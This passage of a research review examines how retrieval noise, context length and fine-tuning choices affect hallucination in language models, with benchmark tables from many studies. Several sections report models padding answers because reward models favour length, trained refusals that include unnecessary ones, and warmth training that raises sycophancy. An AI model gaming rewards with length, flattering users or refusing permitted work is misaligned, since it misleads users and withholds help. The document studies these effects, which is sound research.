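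Retrieval often returns the answer together with passages that lack it. Amiraz and colleagues tested the effect of such passages on Natural Questions by pairing the passage that contained the answer with either a weakly distracting passage (a score below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (above 0.8). They averaged the results over both orders. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the right answer when the model saw only the answer passage, and how many percentage points this fell with each kind of distractor.

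| Model | Accuracy, answer passage only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, strong distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3, 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3, 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A strong distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, compared with 0.5 to 5 points for a weak one. Prompt length is unlikely to explain this 5 to 8 point difference, because both prompts contained two passages. The largest model was among the least affected but still lost 6 points. Refusals would also lower accuracy, so the drop is an upper limit on the increase in false answers.

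All seven models date from 2024. The figures are good evidence that resemblance can mislead a model even when it has been given the right answer, but they don't measure how often this happens in current assistants.

### What training on distracting passages gains

Amiraz and colleagues also used distracting passages as training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages and its correct answer. One training set used the top search results and another used reranked results. In a third set, half the questions came with one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half came with five distracting passages and no answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on other Natural Questions items, as percentages of correct answers:

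| Training passages | Answer missing from passages | Answer in passages | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary search | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Reranked search | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Most distracting | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Training on distracting passages gave the best overall accuracy for both models on all four test collections, except on PopQA, where the larger model scored 0.8 points higher with reranked search. Most of the gain from this training came on questions where no passage contained the answer.

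The difficulty of the passages may not be the only reason. Half of the examples in the distracting training set lacked the answer. The published scores imply that about 31% of the test examples built by the other two methods lacked it, and their training sets were probably similar. The model may have learned to rely on its memory because it had more practice at answering when the passages didn't contain the answer. A fairer comparison would use ordinary search results but leave the answer out half the time.

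The training also never taught the model to abstain, because the target was the correct answer even when no passage contained it. The share of correct answers rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, but the scoring treated refusals and wrong answers the same, so the remaining 68% could be harmless refusals or confident errors.

### When the passages do not contain enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definitive answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which laboratory housed room 404, supposedly the source of the "404" web error. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient.

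The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be true. A passage that dates Lincoln's birth to 1811 would be sufficient context for a wrong answer. The label can therefore be used in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer yet, but sufficient context doesn't rule out factual errors.

When a question is vague, the retrieved passages must contain more information to be sufficient. Suppose a user asks which sport Mia plays, and the documents describe a Mia in New York who plays basketball and a Mia in California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because it distinguishes the two Mias and answers the question for each. They count "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because Paris could be the one in Texas.

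The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label large collections. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They also gave five models those 115 questions, 63 with context that people had judged sufficient and 52 with context they had judged insufficient. In the table, "risk" is selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Risk, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context | Risk, insufficient context |
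|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 40% | 50% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 37% | 54% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 19% | 73% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26% | 35% | 56% | 78% |

The models declined at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but when they answered, most models were usually wrong. On the larger benchmarks, they tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined. They also made errors with sufficient context, so better search alone would not have prevented every error.

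These numbers come from two groups of different questions, and the questions for which search finds too little may also be harder to answer from memory. The gap between 15% and 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore does not measure the effect of removing information from the prompt.

The same problem affects a comparison by Rashtchian and Juan, who report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first percentage appears to cover all the questions, and the second only those for which retrieval had failed. Researchers would need the no-context error rate for the second group alone to measure the effect of adding insufficient passages.

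Joren and colleagues also compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Some of this fall is desirable, since retrieval should let a model answer questions it would otherwise have to decline. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of text may also make models more confident.

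A model that declined every question with insufficient context would be too cautious, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes a passage supplied one missing step or helped them interpret a vague question. A guess on a yes-or-no question also has an even chance of being right.

Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral 7B to decline by fine-tuning it on 2,000 questions, with the answer changed to "I don't know" for 400 of those with insufficient context. On MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, the model then declined 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 training examples all taught it to answer. More than half of the MuSiQue test questions had insufficient context, so if the training questions were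 similar, hundreds of those examples taught it to give answers that the passages didn't support. The researchers also report that the training was unstable, so other versions of the model might have behaved differently.

### Confidence when retrieval is poor

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident when retrieval fails. For example, a model might give 70% confidence to every answer but be right 90% of the time with sufficient context and 50% of the time without it. If the two cases are equally common, its average accuracy is 70% and its expected calibration error is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 20 points when retrieval succeeds and overconfident by 20 points when it fails. A useful test of calibration under noisy retrieval therefore has to report the two cases separately.

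Joren and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models' confidence does not fully reflect this difference. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers, so that a system could decline the riskiest questions. It used the language model's rating of its own answer, with or without a label for sufficient context. Adding the label raised accuracy on the answered questions. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. The label would have added little if the self-ratings had already reflected the quality of the context. It did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, perhaps because Gemma got most of those questions wrong anyway.

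The distracting-effect score is the probability that a model answers at all. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, which Amiraz and colleagues interpret as a tendency to respond with high confidence even when wrong. But a model could be certain to answer and still divide its probability between several films.

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a cleaner design. They paired each of 2,391 questions with three sets of five documents: one with the answer, one without it, and one with two conflicting answers. The correct responses were, respectively, to answer, to decline, and to report the conflict. To stop models from answering from memory, they replaced the names in the documents with invented ones.

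Three of the 16 models did best when prompted to make this distinction. The table averages their results over four prompts.

| Model | Right response, sufficient documents | Right response, insufficient documents | Right response, conflicting documents | Answered when it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 94% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 73% | 66% | 76% | 28% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 41% | 97% | 44% | 19% |

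OLMo declined almost every question with insufficient documents, but it also gave the right response to only 41% of those it could have answered. For both OLMo and gpt-oss-20b, most of the unwarranted answers must have come from conflicting documents, since the two models rarely answered when the information was missing. A model that declines when the answer is missing may still pick one when the documents give two incompatible answers.

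Most of the other models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, scored between 35% and 50% depending on the prompt. The settings may have contributed to these low scores. Every model except gpt-oss-20b had a limit of 64 tokens, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so the scoring could have missed refusals that came late or used other words. The models' internal activations probably contained the information needed to distinguish the three cases, because a simple classifier that read them did so much better than the models' replies did.

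This experiment measures whether models decline to answer but doesn't compare their confidence with their accuracy. Because the names are invented, a "correct" answer is correct only within the documents. All 16 models are open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't give an error rate for the leading commercial assistants of 2026.

### Irrelevance and length

Adding passages also lengthens the prompt, and length alone can reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in mathematics, programming and general knowledge problems. They separately asked each model to recite the information word for word, to check that the model could still find it.

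With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited the information perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at a length of 30,000 tokens, about as many as without the filler. But its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%. Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. It also fell when they blocked the model from processing the filler at all, so that the only remaining difference was the greater distance between the information and the question.

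The size of the effect varied widely. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on school mathematics problems and about 2 on the multiple-choice test, while Gemini gained 6 to 9 points on the mathematics. In the published results, Claude 3.5 lost up to 68 points on the multiple-choice test. However, its rows for two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and writing code, are identical to the last digit. This suggests a copying mistake, so Claude's results need checking.

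Some of the lost accuracy comes from failures to answer, which a grader marks wrong even though the user doesn't receive a false answer. In one example, a model had to find x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that x2 was 100, then concluded that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

Length is probably a small factor in experiments with a few short passages. Ten passages of 100 words add only about 1,300 tokens, whereas Du and colleagues inserted thousands. Length matters more for research agents that read whole web pages. An experimenter could separate the effects of length and distracting content in such a system by replacing each distracting page with an unrelated one of the same length.

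Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant information and then answers from that shorter text. This improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

Even imperfect retrieval can greatly help a model with questions it can't answer from memory. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B answered 6.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly without retrieval and 28.8% with it. It declined to answer less often with retrieval, yet the share of all questions it got wrong fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, fell from 91% to 67%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%.

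An average gain can hide many losses. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, had Falcon3-10B answer 3,600 questions from each of three benchmarks with and without retrieval. They scored each answer's similarity to the correct one and defined the gain for a question as

gain = log (quality with retrieval ÷ quality without retrieval)

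with a tiny constant added to both scores to avoid dividing by zero. The average gain was positive on all three benchmarks, but more than 30% of HotpotQA questions had a negative gain. This doesn't mean that retrieval turned 30% of answers from true to false. If the similarity score slips from 0.82 to 0.80 because of a change in wording, the gain is about −0.02 and the question counts as a loss.

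Dado and colleagues then tried to predict which questions would benefit from retrieval. Measures based on the question alone were useless. Those that also used the retrieved passages did somewhat better, and those that included the model's answers did best. Using retrieval only for questions predicted to benefit produced better answers than using it every time.

Results in medicine are less favourable. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to 200 questions. Half the questions came from real patients, and the rest resembled items from the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered with and without 16 retrieved passages. On average, only 22% of the passages were relevant.

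With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama, which is a drop of 12 and two answers out of 200. Even the larger drop could be due to chance. For example, if retrieval made 31 answers worse and 19 better, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 12 in either direction about 12% of the time. The result is stronger evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

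Statements that cited irrelevant passages were less often true than those that cited relevant ones. The difference was small for GPT-4o (95.2% versus 97.1%) but larger for Llama (85.5% versus 93.8%). The subject of the question could explain this difference, since a well-documented condition is easier both to search for and to answer questions about.

Comparing the same essential points with and without retrieval avoids most of that problem. When none of the 16 passages supported a point, retrieval lowered the chance that Llama's answer included it from 51.3% to 44.8%. When a passage supported the point and Llama cited it, the chance rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. GPT-4o's rates changed in the same directions, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Leaving out a point makes an answer incomplete, but it is not a false claim. The passages supported only about a third of the essential points, so retrieval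 had more opportunities to remove points from answers than to add them.

Kim and colleagues then removed passages that a trained filter judged irrelevant and used the model's first answer to write a better search query. On five other sets of medical exam questions, neither step alone gave consistent gains, but together they raised Llama's accuracy by as much as 12 points over its score without retrieval. GPT-4o improved by 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and not at all on the other three, where it already scored 86% or more without retrieval. These are the best results from tests with six different numbers of passages, so a hospital that had to choose the number in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains.

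## Training experiments on length, detail and unfamiliar facts

Text that helps a model when it is in the prompt can do harm when a developer trains the model on it. A model can copy an obscure actor's date of birth from an article in its prompt. If the developer instead trains the model on a biography that contains the date, the model may learn only that a biography should include an exact date, and it won't have an article to copy from when a user asks about a different actor.

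Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can both teach a model to state things it has not reliably learned. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in an example answer, even if the model has no basis for it. Suppose an example answer places a town called Benedict in Hubbard County, and the model did not learn this in pretraining. The model can fit the example by memorising the county, or by becoming more likely to name some place whenever a question asks for one. Preference training can reward longer and more detailed answers. Once the model has used the facts it recalls reliably, it fills the extra sentences with less reliable claims.

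The two routes are easy to confuse, because a detailed example answer is long and also likely to contain unfamiliar facts.

### Training on more accurate biographies

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested imitation by training Llama 2 7B to write biographies of 500 people and evaluating it on another 183. The base model wrote the training biographies itself, either from memory or with retrieved documents in its prompt.

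The researchers measured accuracy with FActScore. A program splits each biography into short claims, such as "She was born in 1942", and checks each one against Wikipedia. Each biography's score is the percentage of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and the overall score is the average across all the biographies. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention may count as unsupported, so the score only approximates the share of true claims.

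The table gives the score and the average number of claims per biography.

| Training | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, answering from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, answering with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
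| DPO, preferring the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring retrieval-written biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval made the training biographies much more accurate, yet the model fine-tuned on them scored 2.2 points lower than the one fine-tuned on biographies written from memory, a small gap for a test of 183 people. The effect was much larger with DPO, where preferring retrieval-written biographies added about 11 unsupported claims per biography, compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of text, and slightly reduced the number of supported claims.

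Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to information the model did not already have. A difference in style could also contribute. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, so it reinforces anything that distinguishes them. If biographies written with retrieval contain more names and dates, the model can learn to produce more of them without learning which ones are right.

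When both biographies in a pair came from the model's own memory, choosing the more accurate one improved the model's FActScore. But the researchers also used FActScore to choose the biographies, so some of the gain may come from quirks of the measure.

### How a model learns unfamiliar facts

A more direct test sorts individual facts by whether the model can already state them correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts with different worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, as was the case for 36% of the questions.

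They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Because the model answered every question, any fall in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed the test results. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, and the unknown facts had become harmful. When they made up half the training set, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the earlier peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

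Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern with a regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ training facts)

If half the training facts are unknown and the model learns all of them, the last term gives a fall of 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 percentage points, close to the measured fall of 4.2.

Training on unknown facts also made the model less accurate on facts that the base model had reliably recalled. When trained on unknown facts alone, the model answered 95.6% of the easiest test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

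This loss has at least three possible explanations. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. In their experiment, training on one kind of question, such as where a place is, also increased errors on other kinds, such as who founded a company. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the loss to forgetting, in which new facts interfere with stored ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. These explanations are compatible, and the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

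Training on facts that the model got right under some prompts but not others gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts that it always got right. Examples of inconsistently recalled facts apparently help a model to retrieve similar ones.

Another remedy keeps the unfamiliar questions but changes their answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were unfamiliar, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

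All of these results come from one model and short-answer questions. Real training examples often mix familiar and unfamiliar claims in a single paragraph.

### Removing unfamiliar claims from example answers

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary assistant training. They started with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. They then trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on different versions of these answers, using the same training settings each time.

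One version of the experiment replaced answers to factual prompts with the base model's own answers, following the method of Lin and colleagues. Another removed claims to which the base model gave low probability. A third checked the base model's answers against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims.

The main method, Recall Rewrite, keeps the claims in a human answer that the base model can recall. A second model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive an answer that contradicts it. If too little remains to answer the prompt, the rewritten example becomes a refusal. The method kept about 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge.

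The researchers asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 varied subjects, about half of which had no Wikipedia page. The first four columns below cover the biographies. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate, calculated from the number of supported claims and their share of all claims.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share, biographies | Supported share, varied subjects |
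|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| Base model's own | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Base model's own, fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recallable claims only | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims in the biographies, but also half of the supported ones. Removing low-probability claims from the training answers eliminated about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. A hospital might prefer the first result, and someone looking for leads to check might prefer the second.

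The comparison of supported shares overstates the advantage of Recall Rewrite, because the model refused to describe about half of the people. It almost always refused when the ordinary model had made false claims about the person, so the people it did describe were easier. The published FActScores (76.4 for Recall Rewrite and 34.1 for ordinary training) exaggerate the difference further, because they count every refusal as fully supported. The 252 refusals alone contribute 50.4 points, which implies an average of about 52 for the biographies the model wrote.

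Training on the base model's own answers did not help here, although it had helped in Lin and colleagues' experiments with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Training may reinforce errors in the base model's answers, and a 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more errors than the larger Llama 2.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims directly. They kept the prompts, the 1,777 answers and the 302 refusals in the training set, and changed only which factual claims remained in the answers.

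| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Unfamiliar claims clearly made a difference, but training on answers in which half the claims were unfamiliar did as much harm as training on answers in which all of them were. The regression of Gekhman and colleagues would suggest that the harm grows in proportion to the number of unfamiliar claims. Refusals may explain the difference. When every answer in the training set contains only known claims, the model can learn to answer when it recalls the facts and refuse when it doesn't. Unfamiliar claims break that pattern, and the number of refusals in the biographies fell from 214 to 13.

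Shorter training answers can't explain the improvement, because the answers with only known claims were the longest. They averaged 16.5 claims, compared with 12.6 for answers whose factual claims were all unknown. The test covers only one base model and one dataset.

Recall Rewrite also produced some unnecessary refusals. On a test with invented concepts, the model declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, up from 44% with ordinary training, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79% to 71%. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing, which involves few factual claims.

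### Whether reward models favour long answers

Preference training can make answers longer even when it introduces no new facts. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Long Way to Go*, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains artificially generated preferences about conversations.

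On WebGPT, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band. Within bands, 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

They then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

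reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens receives a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 tokens receives 1. On WebGPT, a panel of simulated raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. On the other two datasets, the figures for the two methods were within a point of each other.

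Training for length changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the model trained this way wrote 118 tokens on average. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens, but raters preferred those answers only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length while staying close to the starting model also made the answers more descriptive. Their experiment measured approval rather than truth, so it doesn't show whether the length reward added false claims.

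Newer reward models do not all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using a model to write versions of the solutions that were at least two to three times longer. One reward model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, chose it 56% of the time when it was verbose and 81% when it was concise. Brevity may matter more in a mathematics solution than in a biography.

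*PIKA* (2025) examined five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer received the highest reward-model score for 30.8% of the prompts, against 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, so length accounts for about 10% of the variation in reward. A bias of that size could still lengthen answers if training selects strongly for reward, but the correlation is much weaker than the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT.

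### More false claims without a larger share

After the biography pilot, Lin and colleagues tested how training for helpfulness affects accuracy in a general assistant. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then used DPO with preferences based on how well an answer followed its instruction. An automated judge rated the DPO model's answers higher than those of the same model before DPO 73% of the time.

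The table compares the model before and after DPO on biographies, factual instructions from the Alpaca collection, and FAVA, a mixed set of knowledge-intensive prompts. Claim counts are averages per answer.

| Test | Change in length | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +22% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 |
| Alpaca | +64% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 |
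| FAVA | +69% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 |

DPO increased the number of unsupported claims on all three tests, but on Alpaca it also increased the share of claims that had support. The average Alpaca answer grew from 45.7 to 57.5 claims, and 5.6 of the 11.8 extra claims (47%) were unsupported. Before DPO, 63% of the claims had been unsupported, so the additions lowered that share to 60%.

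The added detail in biographies was less reliable. Of the 11.7 extra claims, 8.2 (70%) were unsupported, compared with 56% before. Extra claims raise the share of errors only if they are less reliable than the claims already in the answer.

On FAVA, FActScore fell, but the supported share of all claims pooled together rose from 45% to 51%. The results differ because FActScore gives every answer equal weight, so an answer with two claims counts as much as one with fifty.

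Both the number and the share of false claims matter to users. If someone takes a single date from a biography, the risk that it is wrong depends on the share of false claims, while someone who publishes the whole biography has to find and correct every false claim in it.

### Comparing answers of similar length

To test whether a training method makes individual claims less reliable, researchers need to compare answers that address the same questions and contain a similar number of claims. Sorting existing answers by length isn't enough, because a model may write long answers mainly about famous people and short ones about obscure people. A better experiment would reward length in only one of two otherwise identical copies of a model, then ask both for the same number of claims about each person.

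The preference data also need balancing, so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues tried this with their reward models. On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Most of the model's predictive power had come from length, and removing it left little to train on.

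One comparison by Lin and colleagues nearly holds length fixed. They trained a second DPO model with the same kind of helpfulness preferences plus pairs that favoured the more accurate answer. On Alpaca, its answers were only 4% shorter than the ordinary DPO model's and contained about as many supported claims (23.1 versus 22.9), but 17% fewer unsupported ones (28.7 versus 34.6). The automated judge rated the two models' answers about equally. The choice of preference pairs therefore affected accuracy even when length barely changed.

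### When preference training reduces errors

Preference training can also reduce false claims. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Dawn After the Dark* when they applied RLHF to Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. They tested both models on 1,000 questions from five fields and counted a claim as a hallucination if GPT-4 judged it false. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination and the average percentage of hallucinated claims per answer, before and after RLHF.

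| Field | Alpaca, answers | Alpaca, claims | Vicuna, answers | Vicuna, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.6 → 67.0 | 30.9 → 28.3 | 72.6 → 70.9 | 27.8 → 25.9 |
| Finance | 73.4 → 70.1 | 29.0 → 28.7 | 73.1 → 70.3 | 25.3 → 23.9 |
| Science | 48.0 → 47.0 | 13.2 → 13.8 | 49.5 → 48.5 | 13.8 → 13.5 |
| Education | 78.8 → 64.0 | 28.9 → 26.3 | 70.8 → 68.3 | 27.6 → 25.4 |
| Open domain | 65.3 → 55.3 | 29.0 → 25.0 | 64.5 → 53.8 | 30.3 → 25.8 |

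Nineteen of the twenty figures fell, although several of the changes are small. Li and colleagues also observed that the answers became more concise. Shorter answers alone could lower the percentage of answers with at least one false claim, but not the percentage of claims that are false, which also fell in most cases.

Much of the contrast with the helpfulness training in *FLAME* comes from the preference data. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to list the false claims in a model's answer and rewrite the answer until it found none, for up to five rounds. They then trained the reward model to score the corrected version higher than the original. The answers in each pair differed in accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues had rewarded how well an answer followed its instruction.

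GPT-4's corrections could contain facts that the smaller models didn't know, so one might expect more errors, given the results of the biography pilot. The training algorithms may explain the difference. DPO directly raises the probability of the preferred text, including its unfamiliar facts. Li and colleagues used a version of RLHF that rewards the better answers generated by the model being trained, so the model never has to imitate GPT-4's text. Neither team tested this explanation, but an experiment could do so by using the same corrected pairs with both algorithms.

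GPT-4 also judged the final answers. If the corrected answers contain a misconception that GPT-4 judges to be true, the training could reinforce it and the test would record an improvement. Human annotators had agreed with GPT-4's judgements on more than 91% of a sample of ChatGPT's answers. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because ChatGPT hadn't received the new training.

### Rewarding accuracy and its cost

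Lin and colleagues also trained a version on accuracy preferences alone. On Alpaca, unsupported claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0 per answer compared with the model before DPO, and supported claims rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5. But the judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary DPO model only 41% of the time, and they contained 5.4 fewer supported claims on average than that model's answers.

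A reward can also combine accuracy and detail. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) scored long answers on the share of claims that were supported (precision) and on whether the answer contained at least 100 claims, then trained Gemma 2B to produce answers with a high combined score. When prompts asked for as much detail as possible, the average answer grew from 66.8 to 135.1 claims, while precision rose from 77.4% to 79.6%. These figures imply that the number of unsupported claims per answer nearly doubled, from about 15 to 28.

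Training Gemma on general preference data alone lowered precision to 69.9%. Huang and Chen could also shift the balance towards accuracy by using more training examples chosen for precision, or towards completeness by using more chosen for the number of claims.

Results from 2026 show a similar trade-off in a newer model, but they don't isolate the reward. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. These are the results for 500 biographies, again with approximate numbers of unsupported claims:

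| Stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% |
| RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% |

Preference training with DPO made the model refuse more biographies, 200 in all. The biographies it did write grew from about 31 to 38 claims on average, and the total number of supported claims rose despite the refusals.

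The benefit was much smaller for the 500 varied subjects, where the model rarely refused. DPO raised the number of unsupported claims from about 2,000 to 2,300, and RLVR brought it back to about 2,000. The share of claims that were supported stayed between 76% and 79% throughout. Each stage used different data as well as a different training method, so these figures can't show whether rewards for accuracy, examples of refusal or something else produced the improvement in biographies.

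## Training experiments on warmth, agreement and confidence

Developers also train models to adopt a particular tone, such as a friendly or confident one. This training need not include new facts. If a model makes more errors afterwards, it may still have its earlier knowledge but use it differently. For example, it might avoid correcting the user to sound friendly, or leave out a caveat to sound confident.

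### Training five models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o to be warmer. They took 1,617 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. The warm style included empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and phrases that validate the user. They then trained each model on the rewritten conversations with supervised fine-tuning.

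The original and warm versions of each model answered the same free-text questions: 500 each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and 125 that tested resistance to conspiracy theories and other disinformation. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a user's relative. GPT-4o graded the answers. A refusal counted as correct on the disinformation test. The researchers excluded refusals elsewhere, so error rates on the other three sets are shares of attempted answers.

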